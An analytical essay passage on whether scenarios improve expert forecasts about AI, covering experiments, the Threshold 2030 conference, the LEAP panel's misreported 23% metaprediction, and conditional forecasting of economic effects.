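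Whether scenarios help may depend on the mistake that experts would otherwise make. Schoemaker argues in MIT Sloan Management Review's *Scenario Planning* that people mostly expect too little change. But LeCompte writes in *Expert Political Judgment*, a review of Tetlock's book, that the rigid experts in Tetlock's study predicted too much change. Imagining new futures would probably improve the forecasts of experts who expect too little change and worsen the forecasts of those who already expect too much.

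The last argument for scenarios is that they give everyone on a panel the same assumptions. If one economist imagines slightly better chatbots and another imagines machines that can do any office job, their employment forecasts will differ even if they agree about economics. If both work from the same scenario, any remaining disagreement is about the consequences. This is a plausible reason to expect clearer discussion, but it doesn't show that the forecasts will be more accurate, and the experiments on accuracy have mostly tested people working alone.

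### Experiments on scenarios as forecasting aids

Schoemaker's experiments had no comparison group. The same people gave ranges before and after using scenarios, so they might have widened their ranges just from thinking again. Kuhn and Sniezek (1996), in *Confidence and Uncertainty in Judgmental Forecasting*, did include a comparison group. Their 186 participants read no scenario, one or two, and then forecast quantities such as Chicago's murder rate over the next fifty years. In contrast to Schoemaker's results, those who read any scenario were more confident in their forecasts than those who read none. Those who read two conflicting scenarios were just as confident as those who read one.

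The two studies also differ in other ways that might matter. Schoemaker's students knew something about the issues they had chosen, while Kuhn and Sniezek gave psychology undergraduates unfamiliar subjects. Kuhn and Sniezek also measured uncertainty separately from confidence and found that uncertainty did vary with the number and type of scenarios. People can feel more confident that they understand a subject and still give a wider range.

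Two experiments with sales data also found that scenarios increased confidence. In 1987 Steven Schnaars and Martin Topol gave people past sales figures along with optimistic, pessimistic and middling scenarios. Their participants became more confident but no more accurate. Önkal, Sayım and Gönül (2013), in *Scenarios as channels of forecast advice*, gave participants past data and a statistical model's forecast, with a best-case scenario, a worst-case scenario, both or neither. Participants made best-case forecasts, worst-case forecasts and a single best guess, first alone and then as a group. Scenarios made them more confident in their ranges.

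In *When providing optimistic and pessimistic scenarios can be detrimental to judgmental demand*, Goodwin, Gönül and Önkal (2019) report a clearer test of accuracy, because they knew the right answers. They invented 20 weeks of sales figures for each of six phones and tablets by adding random noise to a constant 125 units, so the best forecast for the next week was always 125. They randomly divided 68 business students into three groups. One group saw only the sales figures. The other two also read an optimistic and a pessimistic scenario for each product, written in mild language for one group and strong language for the other. For one phone, the optimistic scenario described good reviews and the pessimistic one a dispute with a supplier.

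Students missed 125 by an average of 16.9 units without scenarios, 24.3 with mild scenarios and 23.4 with strong ones. Ordinary forecasting software missed by 10.7. The scenarios did not reduce overconfidence either. All but six of the 408 answers implied that sales varied less than they did, and the three groups did not differ significantly.

Goodwin and colleagues traced the extra error to the last week of data. People tend to mistake a random rise for the start of a trend, and students with scenarios did so even more. They seem to have believed the optimistic scenario and ignored the pessimistic one after a good week, and done the opposite after a bad week. These students still rated the scenarios above 4 out of 5 for usefulness for forecasting, so participants' satisfaction is poor evidence that an exercise worked.

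The experiment put scenarios at a disadvantage, since the figures were random and nothing in the stories could improve a forecast. A scenario that gave an expert new information about a real market might do better. The students also received ready-made scenarios. Goodwin and colleagues cite research in which people who wrote their own were less overconfident, and suggest having separate groups work on the optimistic and pessimistic futures so that neither gets ignored.

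In the experiments in *Sequential and simultaneous multiple explanation*, writing several explanations made people more willing to delay a decision and look for information, but it could also make them feel that they had enough good explanations and needed no more data.

### Real experts and real events

In *Effect of Scenario Planning on Field Experts’ Judgment of Long-Range Investment Decisions*, Phadnis, Caplice and colleagues (2014) ran workshops at US transportation agencies. Shippers, carriers and government planners whose work involved such decisions judged whether to build particular roads, rail lines and port facilities for the next 30 years. A few days before the workshop, each expert recommended for or against every project and said how confident they were. The researchers then randomly assigned each expert to one of three or four scenarios, keeping the mix of professions similar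 across scenarios. The experts read their scenario, spent the morning discussing it in a group, and heard about the other scenarios after lunch.

Between the first questionnaire and the last, 55% of the judgments changed at a state transportation department and 70% changed at an ocean port. Average confidence at the port barely moved, from 0.811 to 0.814, because the changes roughly canceled out. A researcher who looked only at the average would have concluded that the workshop had no effect.

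After the morning session, experts were more favorable to projects that were useful in their assigned scenario and less favorable to the others. There was no group without scenarios, so some of the changes could have come from experts simply reconsidering their views. But the scenarios were assigned at random, and reconsideration alone would not make experts' views follow the scenario they were given. Panels that discuss only one future before forecasting risk a similar bias. After considering all the scenarios, the experts also preferred more flexible ways of making some investments, the kind of benefit scenario planners usually promise.

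None of these recommendations could be scored against later events. The best evidence that could be scored this way comes from the US intelligence tournament. Mellers, Ungar and colleagues (2014, *Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament*) randomly assigned forecasters to scenario training, probability training or no training in the first year. Scenario training, which took about 45 minutes, taught people to imagine new futures and use decision trees. It also warned them against expecting too much change and against giving a question's possible outcomes probabilities that add up to more than 100%. Probability training taught them to start from how often similar events had happened, average several estimates and watch for overconfidence.

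The table gives average Brier scores, on the original scale from 0 (best) to 2, for forecasts made at different times while a question was open.

| Forecasters | Training | First week | Middle two weeks | Last week |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Working alone | None | 0.44 | 0.40 | 0.31 |
| Working alone | Scenario | 0.41 | 0.40 | 0.29 |
| Working alone | Probability | 0.40 | 0.36 | 0.29 |
| In teams | None | 0.42 | 0.33 | 0.22 |
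| In teams | Scenario | 0.36 | 0.33 | 0.24 |
| In teams | Probability | 0.35 | 0.30 | 0.19 |

Over the whole year, scenario training was better than no training (p < .001) but worse than probability training (p = .026). Its advantage appeared mainly in the first week, perhaps because imagining possibilities matters most before news rules many of them out.

This is the most encouraging result for scenarios. Its difference from Tetlock's earlier finding makes sense, because the training warned against the error that had produced the 158%. The result does not show what happens when experts write a full scenario before each forecast, and it is weak evidence about forecasts for 2040 because the questions stayed open for an average of only 102 days. An organizer who has only 45 minutes for preparation should still use them for probability training.

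### Threshold 2030

The Threshold 2030 conference shows what a scenario panel on AI does in practice. In October 2024, the research group Convergence Analysis and Metaculus brought 30 economists, AI policy experts and forecasters to Boston for two days to consider the economic effects of AI by 2030. The attendees received three scenarios:

- AI systems are better versions of the language models of 2024 and still need human direction.
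- AI systems outperform people on 95% of well-scoped tasks but are worse at combining tasks and need oversight.
- AI systems outperform people at all cognitive work and can replace workers in nearly any job.

The organizers asked attendees to set aside their own expectations about AI progress and write about what each scenario would mean for wages, prices, government and law. On the second day, five groups drew causal diagrams. One linked the length of clinical trials, which anyone can measure, to the productivity of the whole economy through drug regulation. The groups used their diagrams to make predictions for 2030, assuming the third scenario had come true. Attendees also proposed more than 80 forecasting questions.

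Separately, the attendees answered ten questions on Metaculus's website according to what they expected to happen. These forecasts were much less extreme than the futures they had written. For the third scenario, some attendees had described 40% unemployment and a government-paid basic income. The forecasts were for 9% fewer programmers in 2030, 6% more physicians, and only a small rise in unemployment worldwide.

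The two sets of answers need not conflict. Suppose an attendee expects 40% unemployment in the third scenario and 5% otherwise, and gives that scenario a 5% chance. The average expectation is

0.05 × 40% + 0.95 × 5% = 6.75%

and the median forecast is still 5%. It would take each attendee's probabilities for the scenarios to tell whether they were being consistent or simply forgot the dramatic futures when they came to forecast.

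The conference can't show whether imagining the futures changed anyone's forecast, because attendees answered the Metaculus questions in their own time during the first day and no similar group made forecasts without doing the writing exercises. It also can't show the effect of the debates, in which attendees argued over whether workers' share of national income would rise or fall by 2030 and mostly came to expect little change. The conference is better judged by its diagrams and questions, which a survey would not have produced.

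### Four sequences

An organizer who wants both scenarios and probabilities can arrange them in several ways:

| Sequence | What it can show | What stays unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Scenarios, then probabilities | What experts think after detailed preparation | What they would have said without it |
| Probabilities, then scenarios | What experts think unaided, and which futures they neglect | Whether the scenarios would change their forecasts |
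| Probabilities, scenarios, probabilities again | How far each expert moved, and in which direction | Whether the scenarios caused the movement |
| Random assignment to scenarios or another task | The average effect of the scenarios | The effect on any one expert |

Putting scenarios first makes sense when the organizer has good reason to think they help. Otherwise it is the riskiest choice, because nobody can later remove the scenarios' influence on the probabilities. Collecting probabilities first takes only a few minutes and preserves a record of what the panel forecast without scenarios. It also lets the panel spend its time on futures that its members consider unlikely but can't dismiss.

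Asking experts for their probabilities again after they build scenarios measures how much their forecasts change, but as with group discussion, some of the change may come from reconsidering the question. Experts may also guess what the organizer hopes to find and adjust their answers to fit, or they may stay close to their first number, which would make the scenarios seem less influential than they were.

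Only random assignment can separate these causes, and it works best when all the experts give estimates at both the start and the end. Suppose 40 experts give probabilities for an event, with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points. If a randomly chosen half do scenario work and the organizer compares only the final answers, the difference between the two groups' averages has a standard error of 20 × √(2/20), or about 6 points. If everyone also gives a first estimate, and individual changes have a standard deviation of 8 points, the organizer can compare the groups' average changes instead, and the standard error falls to 8 × √(2/20), or about 2.5 points.

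The other 20 experts should spend the same amount of time on another useful task, such as studying how often similar events have happened. Otherwise the scenario group's forecasts might differ only because that group thought about the question for longer. The other 20 can do the scenario work after giving their final estimates, so nobody misses it. This design can show how the scenarios changed the forecasts, but not whether they improved them.

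## Using ready-made scenarios as answer options

Scenarios can also be the answer options in a survey. Respondents read a few short descriptions of the future and say how likely each is to match the world on a certain date. The Forecasting Research Institute asked such a question in mid-2025, in the first round of its repeated survey about AI progress, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP). The institute first published the result, 23% for "rapid" progress, as a probability, but respondents had forecast the percentage of votes that scenario would receive.

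### The panel and its three scenarios

*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes the project's panel of 339 experts, of whom 119 worked on AI policy, 76 were computer scientists, 76 worked in the AI industry and 68 were economists. Sixty superforecasters and 1,400 members of the public answered the same questions for comparison. Each monthly survey has five or six questions, and respondents explain their forecasts in writing. The institute pays experts about $167 per survey and gives prizes for accuracy, so it needs questions that it can score.

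The scenario question describes AI at the end of 2030 in three versions:

| | Slow progress | Moderate progress | Rapid progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research | Writes literature reviews like a capable PhD student | Speeds up work on solar cells or fusion, without revolutions | Does years of research in days, weeks or months |
| Freelance software jobs | About half of those that take a person eight hours | Almost all that take up to five days | Outperforms every human freelancer |
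| Fiction | Respectable short stories | Novels that need only normal editing | Novels worthy of a Pulitzer Prize |
| Driving | No car can drive itself everywhere | Robotaxis go wherever a human driver can | Robotaxis are 99.9% safer than human drivers and can go off-road |
| Household robots | Make coffee and load dishwashers in some homes, slowly | Do this in any US home as fast as most people | Do this in any home in the world, and fix the plumbing |

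The descriptions concern what AI can do, not how widely people use it. An ability counts only if AI is about as reliable as a human professional and costs no more than that person's salary for the same time.

Respondents then forecast what percentage of LEAP panelists would say, at the end of 2030, that each scenario best matched the general level of AI progress. The experts' average answers were 28% for slow and 23% for rapid, which leaves 49% for moderate. The median for rapid was 20%, and the middle half of the experts answered between 10% and 30%.

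In their November 2025 report, Connacher Murphy and colleagues wrote that the average expert saw a 23% chance that the world would most closely mirror the rapid scenario. The Forecasting Research Institute's announcement on the Effective Altruism Forum described this simply as a 23% chance of a rapid scenario in which AI writes prize-worthy novels and develops cures for cancer. Yarrow Bouchard, a regular contributor to the forum, objected in *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel"*, and Murphy replied on the forum.

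### No option for near-stagnation

Bouchard's original complaint was about the slowest option, because an AI that can do half of all day-long freelance software jobs seemed to Bouchard close to artificial general intelligence. Bouchard also pointed out that Metaculus forecasters did not expect a reliable household robot until mid-2032. A respondent who expects AI to improve very little can only choose "slow". The lack of a slower option could also influence other respondents, who may take the slowest scenario listed as the least progress they should expect.

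Murphy answered that "slow" is still the best match for a world with even less progress, and that the panelists could understand this. More scenarios would have lengthened a question already more than three pages long, and tired respondents give worse answers. Other questions in the survey allowed forecasts of little progress. Murphy added that some people had made the opposite complaint, that AI had already reached the slow scenario.

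Benjamin Tereick, who had recommended a major grant to the institute, argued that the results counted against a strong framing effect. He reasoned that if most experts had found the slow scenario wildly ambitious, they would have given it far more than 28%. Bouchard replied that a high percentage for "slow" could equally have been taken as proof that respondents had seen through the wording. Bouchard is right that researchers cannot detect a framing effect from one version of a question, because the 28% reflects both what the experts expected and any influence from the options. They would need a second version to separate the two.

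Murphy's reply settles which scenario a forecast of stagnation belongs to. But readers still can't tell how much of the 28% reflects forecasts of a near-halt in progress and how much reflects forecasts of robots that load dishwashers. Murphy and colleagues blurred this distinction themselves when they summarized the slow scenario as a plateau "at close-to-current levels", though Bouchard had read the scenario's description as nearly general intelligence.

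### A best match need not come true

Suppose that in 2030 AI outperforms every freelance programmer and finishes years of research in weeks, but its novels are dull and household robots still can't fix a sink. Panelists might well still choose "rapid" as the closest of the three scenarios. The chance that "rapid" is the best match is therefore higher than the chance that everything in its description comes true. The difference is probably large because the description is so detailed.

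Asking respondents how likely each of the three scenarios is to be the "best match" allows their probabilities to add up to exactly 100%, because one scenario will always be the closest. The probabilities that the full descriptions come true should add up to far less, because the three descriptions leave out most possible futures.

The report included this qualification only in some places, and the announcement left it out. Murphy agreed that the results needed it and promised to restore it. Tereick called the omission slightly inaccurate but not a big issue. But it matters a lot for anyone who takes 23% as the chance that AI will be writing Pulitzer-worthy novels by 2030, because the experts never gave a probability for that.

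### A forecast of votes is not a forecast of events

On November 20, Bouchard raised the more basic problem that the respondents hadn't given probabilities. Bouchard compared reading their answers as probabilities to misreading an election forecast. A forecaster who expects a candidate to win 55% of the vote may think the candidate has a 90% chance of winning. Similarly, a panelist who expects 30% of colleagues to choose "slow" would write 30% whether they were certain of that estimate or had little confidence in it.

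Another forum member, who writes as titotal, worked out an example. A panelist thinks there is a 23% chance of rapid progress. If it happens, the panelist expects 90% of the panel to say so. If it doesn't, 20% of the panel will choose "rapid" anyway. The expected share of votes for "rapid" is

0.23 × 90% + 0.77 × 20% = 20.7% + 15.4% ≈ 36%.

The panelist's belief is 23%, but the expected vote is 36%. The best answer also depends on how the institute scores it. The table shows this panelist's expected error for three possible answers, with shares written as decimals.

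| Answer | Expected squared error | Expected absolute error |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.113 | **0.161** |
| 23% | 0.104 | 0.177 |
| 36% | **0.087** | 0.248 |

Squared error penalizes large misses heavily, so the panelist's best answer is the average of the two possible results, even though the panel will never split that way. With absolute error, each point above 20% brings the answer one point closer to the result in 23% of cases and one point further away in the other 77%, so the panelist should stay at 20%. According to titotal, LEAP scores the question by squared error, but 23% is not the best answer under either rule.

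The calculation can also run backward, from a forecast of votes to a belief. If v is the forecast share, h the share that would choose "rapid" after rapid progress, and f the share that would choose it otherwise, then the panelist's probability of rapid progress is

p = (v − f) / (h − f).

For v = 23%, titotal's assumptions of h = 90% and f = 20% give a belief of 4%. Keeping h at 90% and lowering f to 10% gives 16%, while h = 70% and f = 5% give 28%. LEAP did not ask panelists for h and f, so nobody can recover their beliefs from the published figure.

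Most panelists probably didn't do this arithmetic. David Mathers, one of the forecasters, had cited the 23% as a probability in an argument with Bouchard and then admitted misunderstanding the question. Others may have read it the same way and given their own probability of rapid progress. If so, the original report described their answers more accurately than the corrected one does. Even Murphy and colleagues described the question inconsistently. They wrote in one passage that respondents forecast what the "average LEAP panelist" would say, and in a footnote that respondents gave the probability that panelists would choose each scenario.

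By December 2, the institute had corrected the report and the announcement, which now both state that the average expert thinks 23% of LEAP panelists will choose the rapid scenario. Ezra Karger, the institute's research director, maintained that the error had no large effect on the report, whose five main findings each rest on several pieces of evidence. That is fair, and titotal agreed that the rest of the report was still valid. But few of the 18 questions asked about AI progress in general, and this one had produced a figure that was easy to repeat. In a blog post that December, Wladawsky-Berger (2025) still wrote that the average expert saw only a 23% chance of rapid progress.

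### Why the institute asked about votes

LEAP used a metaprediction, a forecast of what a group of people will later say, because there will be no agreed record of whether the world of 2030 was closer to the moderate scenario or the rapid one. At the end of 2030, the institute can count the panel's votes, score every forecast and reward the most accurate forecasters.

Karger's second reason concerned panelists who would call any future "rapid". Their own verdicts are uninformative, but they may still know what their colleagues will say, and the prize gives them a reason to report that honestly. In reply, titotal pointed out that the answers remain ambiguous. A panelist might forecast 50% because they think rapid progress is as likely as not, or because they expect the panel to vote at random whatever happens.

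Metaprediction also requires respondents to forecast who will vote. The number of experts who completed a survey fell by 23% between LEAP's first and second rounds. If people who find AI exciting are more likely to stay on the panel until 2030, the vote could lean toward "rapid" for reasons unrelated to AI progress.

Asking about a majority avoids part of the difficulty. Suppose titotal's panelist were asked for the probability that more than half of the panel will choose "rapid". A 90% share is a majority and a 20% share is not, so the correct answer is 23%, the same probability the panelist gives to the rapid scenario. Mistaken votes no longer affect the answer unless there are enough to change the majority.

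LEAP used this form in spring 2026, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026). It asked for the probability that, before 2100, more than half of the panelists will agree that artificial general intelligence exists, under a written definition. The median expert answered 80%. This is still a forecast of the panel's judgment, and a majority could apply the definition too strictly or too loosely. But a journalist who reported it as an 80% chance that artificial general intelligence will exist before 2100 would make a much smaller mistake than the one made with the 23% figure.

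### Ten percent in one survey, twenty in another

The institute used the same scenarios in a separate survey for the 2026 paper *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, mainly to get economic forecasts for each scenario. LEAP repeated its scenario question in February 2026. These are the median answers for "rapid":

| Group | Economic survey | LEAP, February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Economists | 10% | 20% |
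| AI industry and policy experts | 15% | 23% |
| Superforecasters | 10% | 15% |
| General public | 19% | 20% |

In the economic survey, respondents imagined a panel of experts at the end of 2030 and gave the probability that each scenario would be the panel's most common choice, rather than its share of the votes. If LEAP kept its original wording in February, an economist could have answered 10% in one survey and 20% in the other without changing their mind.

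To see how, take an economist who gives the median answers from the economic survey, which were about 40% for slow, 50% for moderate and 10% for rapid. Suppose this economist expects the panel's votes to split as follows:

| Most common choice | Votes for slow | Votes for moderate | Votes for rapid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 60% | 35% | 5% |
| Moderate | 20% | 60% | 20% |
| Rapid | 5% | 35% | 60% |

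The expected share of votes for "rapid" is then

0.40 × 5% + 0.50 × 20% + 0.10 × 60% = 18%,

which is close to the 20% that LEAP's economists gave. On the same assumptions, the answer for "slow" would fall from 40% to about 35%, but LEAP's economists gave only 25%. The wording could therefore explain most of the gap for "rapid" and about a third of the gap for "slow". It could also explain why the public's answers hardly differed, since the same splits would raise the public's 19% only to about 22%. I made up these splits to illustrate the effect, so the calculation shows that wording could have caused much of the gap, not that it did.

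The two surveys also differed in whom they recruited and when they ran. LEAP recruited leading economists who work on AI, while the economic survey also included growth specialists and well-known economists from any field. LEAP collected its answers between February 9 and March 2, while the economic survey had been running since October. Timing is the weaker explanation for the gap, because the median for all LEAP experts was 20% both in mid-2025 and in February 2026. The economic survey also showed respondents the average forecasts from LEAP's first round, including 22.3% for "rapid". If that number acted as an anchor, it probably raised their answers and narrowed the gap.

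Anyone comparing the surveys also has to distinguish means from medians. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, a summary with the same title as the paper, gives 14% as the probability economists assign to rapid progress. That is a mean, like LEAP's 23%, while the 10% and 20% in the table are medians. When it presents this headline figure, the summary also leaves out the imagined panel, shortening the question in much the same way as the first LEAP report did.

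Morningstar's *AI Isn't the Boom, or the Bust, Many Expect* made the reverse mistake and reported an average probability as a share of people. It said that 61% of economists expect moderate or rapid progress by 2030. In the survey, economists gave moderate progress an average probability of 47.4% and rapid progress 14.0%, which add up to about 61%. If every economist had given exactly those probabilities, all of them would have thought moderate or rapid progress more likely than not.

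### The missing framing tests

A randomized test within one panel would show how much the wording matters. In November 2025, Murphy promised to share more about LEAP's own framing tests. The Forecasting Research Institute's summaries of the spring and summer 2026 surveys, including *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) and *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness*, report no results from them. Both use the slow and rapid scenarios as assumptions for other forecasts, so any confusion about what the scenarios mean could also affect those forecasts.

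LEAP has enough experts for the test. In February 2026, 231 of them answered the scenario question, and the middle half of their answers for "rapid" ranged from 10% to 30%. That suggests a standard deviation of about 15 points. If the institute gave each version to a random half of the experts, the difference between the two averages would have a standard error of about 15 × √(2/115), or 2 points, so an effect of 10 points would be easy to detect.

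### A better set of questions

After the dispute, titotal proposed asking for the panelist's own belief and the forecast of the panel separately. With Bouchard's missing option added, the set could look like this:

1. What is the probability that each of these will describe AI at the end of 2030: less progress than "slow", slow, moderate, rapid, or none of these because progress was too uneven?
2. What is the probability that each of the five will be the panel's most common choice at the end of 2030?
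3. If you yourself would choose "rapid" in 2030, what percentage of the panel do you think would agree with you?

The first question provides the number that readers thought the 23% was. The institute can't score it objectively, but it can score the second question, and it can score the third for panelists who choose "rapid". The third question also helps catch misreadings. Suppose a panelist gives rapid progress a 15% chance and expects nearly everyone to recognize it, but gives "rapid" a 40% chance of winning the vote. That panelist has either misunderstood a question or expects the panel to choose "rapid" even when progress isn't rapid. The online form could include a follow-up question to find out which explanation is correct.

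The direct question should come first, so that thinking about colleagues' votes doesn't influence the answer. To measure the effect Bouchard suspected, the institute could give a random half of the panel only the original three scenarios. If the other half moved many points from "slow" to "less progress than slow", readers would learn how much of the 28% reflected an expectation of near-stagnation. If "moderate" and "rapid" lost points as well, the original list had probably made respondents expect more progress than they otherwise would. The extra questions would add little work, because respondents spend most of their time on the long descriptions and need to read them only once.

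## Asking for forecasts conditional on a scenario

Once experts have said how likely a scenario is, researchers can ask them for conditional forecasts, which predict what would follow if a stated event or scenario occurred. An unconditional forecast should reflect everything the expert believes, including how likely each scenario is. With both kinds, researchers can try to tell whether experts disagree about how fast AI will improve or about how it will affect the economy.

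The Forecasting Research Institute's 2026 paper *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* uses this design with the slow, moderate and rapid scenarios that LEAP also used. Its final sample had 69 economists, 52 AI experts (27 from industry and 25 from policy), 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the public. Between October 2025 and February 2026, they answered questions in roughly this order:

1. What are your general views on AI's effects by 2050?
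2. How likely is each scenario for the end of 2030?
3. What will unemployment, inflation and a few other quantities be in 2026?
4. What will each of 15 economic and social measures be in 2030 and 2050, first unconditionally and then in each scenario?
5. What would six policies do to growth and employment?

Respondents gave their unconditional forecasts after reading all three scenarios, which may have influenced their answers. They also saw a chart of past data beside each question, and the researchers suspect that it may have anchored some forecasts to history.

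These are the economists' median forecasts for three of the measures. Growth is the yearly rise in gross domestic product (GDP) after inflation, averaged over five years. Participation is the share of people aged 16 and over who have a job or are looking for one.

| | Recent value | 2030 | 2030 if rapid | 2050 | 2050 if rapid |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Growth | 2.4% | 2.5% | 3.3% | 2.5% | 3.5% |
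| Participation | 62.6% | 61.0% | 59.3% | 58.3% | 55.0% |
| Wealth held by the richest 10% | 71.2% | 73.2% | 75.0% | 75.0% | 80.0% |

The AI experts' median forecast for growth by 2050 in the rapid scenario was higher, at 5.3%. No group's forecast was close to the 30% a year that some researchers have discussed. Economists mostly explained their modest forecasts by noting that firms took decades to adopt earlier technologies such as electricity.

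### Checking the parts against the whole

If one of the three scenarios must be the best match, an expert's unconditional expectation should equal the average of the conditional ones, weighted by the scenarios' probabilities. The economists' median forecasts for growth to 2030 were 2.0% in the slow scenario, 2.6% in the moderate and 3.3% in the rapid. Their mean probabilities for the scenarios were 39%, 47% and 14%, which gives

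0.39 × 2.0% + 0.47 × 2.6% + 0.14 × 3.3% ≈ 2.5%,

the same as their unconditional median. The same calculation works less well for participation in 2050:

| | Weighted average of scenarios | Unconditional median |
|---|---|---|
| Growth, 2030 | 2.5% | 2.5% |
| Growth, 2050 | 2.6% | 2.5% |
| Participation, 2030 | 60.8% | 61.0% |
| Participation, 2050 | 57.6% | 58.3% |

This check is rough because the rule applies to means, and most of these figures are medians. Someone who assigns 80% probability to 2% growth and 20% to 10% growth has a median forecast of 2% but a mean of 3.6%. Group figures can also match when individuals' forecasts are incoherent, because answers that are too high can offset answers that are too low.

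The written explanations in the paper's appendix suggest that this happened. One economist forecast 2%, 3% and 4% for the three scenarios and 3.5% unconditionally. A weighted average of the three forecasts can reach 3.5% only if the rapid scenario has at least a 50% chance, but three quarters of economists gave it 20% or less. A superforecaster gave 2.5% for the slow scenario, higher figures for the other two, and 2.5% unconditionally. This respondent seems to have used the slow scenario as the unconditional forecast and ignored the chance of the other two.

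The researchers checked the median forecasts with seven rules, or "flags". The only one that used the scenario probabilities was extremely lenient. As the paper states it, the rule flagged an unconditional forecast only if it differed from the weighted average by more than five times the forecast itself. Someone who forecast 2.5% growth would have passed unless the scenarios implied more than 15% or less than −10%. For participation, the rule could never have flagged anyone, because five times 61% is more than 100%.

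A second rule flagged unconditional forecasts outside the range of the three conditional ones. Such a forecast contradicts the conditional ones, whether the forecasts are medians or means. The other rules flagged likely typing errors and unusual patterns, such as higher growth in the moderate scenario than in the rapid one.

The researchers invited experts and superforecasters to review flagged answers but told them to keep any they meant. They then removed only the forecasts that still broke the range rule. For growth, this left 64 of the 69 economists with forecasts for both years, but only 261 of the 401 members of the public, whom the researchers had not asked to revise. The medians changed little. The economists' median forecast for growth to 2030 in the rapid scenario fell from 3.5% to 3.3%.

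Coherence also matters for accuracy. For yes-or-no events, the rule that connects conditional and unconditional forecasts is

P(H and X) = P(H) × P(X given H).

*Dominating countably many forecasts* (2014) credits the Italian mathematician Bruno de Finetti with showing that coherent forecasts must satisfy a condition of this kind. Suppose a respondent gives rapid progress a 20% chance. They give growth above 3% a 50% chance if progress is rapid, a 25% chance if it isn't, and a 40% chance overall. The first three answers imply an overall chance of 30% (10% with rapid progress plus 20% without it), so the four answers are not coherent.

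*Probabilistic coherence and proper scoring rules* (2007) proves that for any incoherent set of forecasts, some coherent set will score better whatever happens. The result holds for the Brier score and other proper scoring rules, under which people do best by stating the probabilities they believe. In this example, changing the forecasts from 10%, 20% and 40% to 13.3%, 23.3% and 36.7% improves the score whatever happens. The table shows the sum of the three forecasts' squared errors, so lower is better.

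| What happens | Incoherent forecasts | Coherent forecasts |
|---|---|---|
| Rapid progress, growth above 3% | 1.2100 | 1.2067 |
| No rapid progress, growth above 3% | 1.0100 | 1.0067 |
| Growth of 3% or less | 0.2100 | 0.2067 |

The improvement is certain but tiny, and the arithmetic isn't enough to tell which of the original beliefs was wrong. As with the separate routes to a theft of model weights, it is better to show respondents the contradiction and let them decide what to change.

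### Pace or effects

The researchers also wanted to know why economic forecasts differ. Tom Cunningham had concluded in 2025 that people mainly disagree about how fast AI will improve, and much less about the economics. To test this, the researchers split the variance of the forecasts, a measure of their spread, into four parts.

They illustrate the method with two imaginary forecasters of growth in 2030 and combine the slow and moderate scenarios into one:

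| Forecaster | Chance of rapid | Growth if rapid | Growth otherwise |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40% | 8.0% ± 0.9 | 2.0% ± 0.6 |
| B | 10% | 6.0% ± 0.9 | 2.4% ± 0.6 |

The figures after ± are standard deviations. Giving each forecaster equal weight, the chance of rapid progress is 25%. Average growth in the rapid scenario is (0.4 × 8 + 0.1 × 6)/0.5 = 7.6%, because A accounts for most of the probability of that scenario. Average growth otherwise is 2.24%. The variance between the scenarios is

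0.25 × 0.75 × (7.6 − 2.24)² ≈ 5.4.

The total variance is about 6.0, so 89% of it lies between scenarios. Most of that, 78 percentage points, comes from each forecaster's own uncertainty about which scenario will happen. The other 11 points come from their disagreement about its probability. If real experts were like A and B, Cunningham would be right, but the economists' answers were very different:

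| Source of variance | A and B | Economists, growth in 2030 | Economists, participation in 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own uncertainty about pace | 78% | 4.9% | 3.5% |
| Disagreement about pace | 11% | 0.3% | 0.2% |
| Own uncertainty within a scenario | 7.8% | 78.7% | 56.7% |
| Disagreement within a scenario | 3.1% | 16.1% | 39.7% |

Economists' forecasts differed far more because they disagreed about what would happen within a scenario than because they disagreed about pace. Each economist was also very uncertain, and this uncertainty was larger than the disagreement between economists. The AI experts, superforecasters and public also disagreed more about effects than about pace. In these groups too, individual uncertainty was larger than disagreement, except in the AI experts' forecasts of participation in 2050, where disagreement made up 62% of the variance.

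The economists disagreed about the pace of AI progress. The middle half of the probabilities they gave the slow scenario ranged from 17% to 60%. Even large disagreements had little effect on their growth forecasts, because they expected growth to be only about a percentage point higher with rapid progress than with slow progress.

A simpler comparison supports the result. Economists who gave the rapid scenario an above-median probability had a median unconditional growth forecast of 2.6% for 2030, against 2.2% for the rest, and the two groups' answers overlapped heavily. Views about the scenario's effects made a bigger difference. About a quarter of economists expected growth of at least 5% by 2030 in the rapid scenario. Their median forecast for participation in 2050 under that scenario was 46.6%, compared with 58.0% for the others.

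One weakness of the method is that the researchers asked for 10th and 90th percentiles only unconditionally and for the rapid scenario, so they had to calculate the spread of the slow and moderate scenarios by subtraction. Some answers made this impossible. Suppose someone gives rapid progress a 20% chance, and their growth forecast has a standard deviation of 4 points in that scenario and 1.5 points unconditionally. The rapid scenario alone contributes 0.2 × 4² = 3.2 to the total variance, which should be only 1.5² = 2.25. The researchers dropped such forecasts. These made up 6% to 16% of economists' forecasts, depending on the question, according to the paper's table, but 11% to 21% according to its text. For some questions, more than 40% of the public's forecasts were dropped.

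Combining the slow and moderate scenarios also counts some disagreement about pace as disagreement about effects, but this probably matters little for growth in 2030. The economists' medians for the two scenarios differ by 0.6 points. If the share of probability they give to "slow" has a standard deviation of about 0.3, this miscounting adds roughly 0.03 to a total variance of 2.2, or one or two of the 16 percentage points.

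### What respondents assume about the scenario

Two people who assume rapid progress may still imagine different futures. Each scenario covers research, software, art and robotics. The researchers found that respondents who departed from the descriptions mostly imagined faster progress in cognitive work and slower progress in robotics. Some may also have imagined AI that barely met the description of rapid progress, while others imagined AI far beyond it. The researchers think these differences were too small to change their conclusion about the pace of progress and its effects.

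That is plausible for 2030 but less so for 2050, because the scenarios describe AI only up to the end of 2030. One economist expected AI to reach the level of the rapid scenario by 2050 whatever happened before 2030. Another saw a substantial chance of an AI takeoff between those dates in every scenario. Respondents who expected slower progress after 2030 would have given different forecasts for the same scenario, and the method would have counted this as disagreement about effects. This may partly explain why disagreement within scenarios rises from 11.6% of the variance in participation forecasts for 2030 to 39.7% for 2050. To avoid the problem, a survey about 2050 should describe AI in 2050, or at least its path until then.

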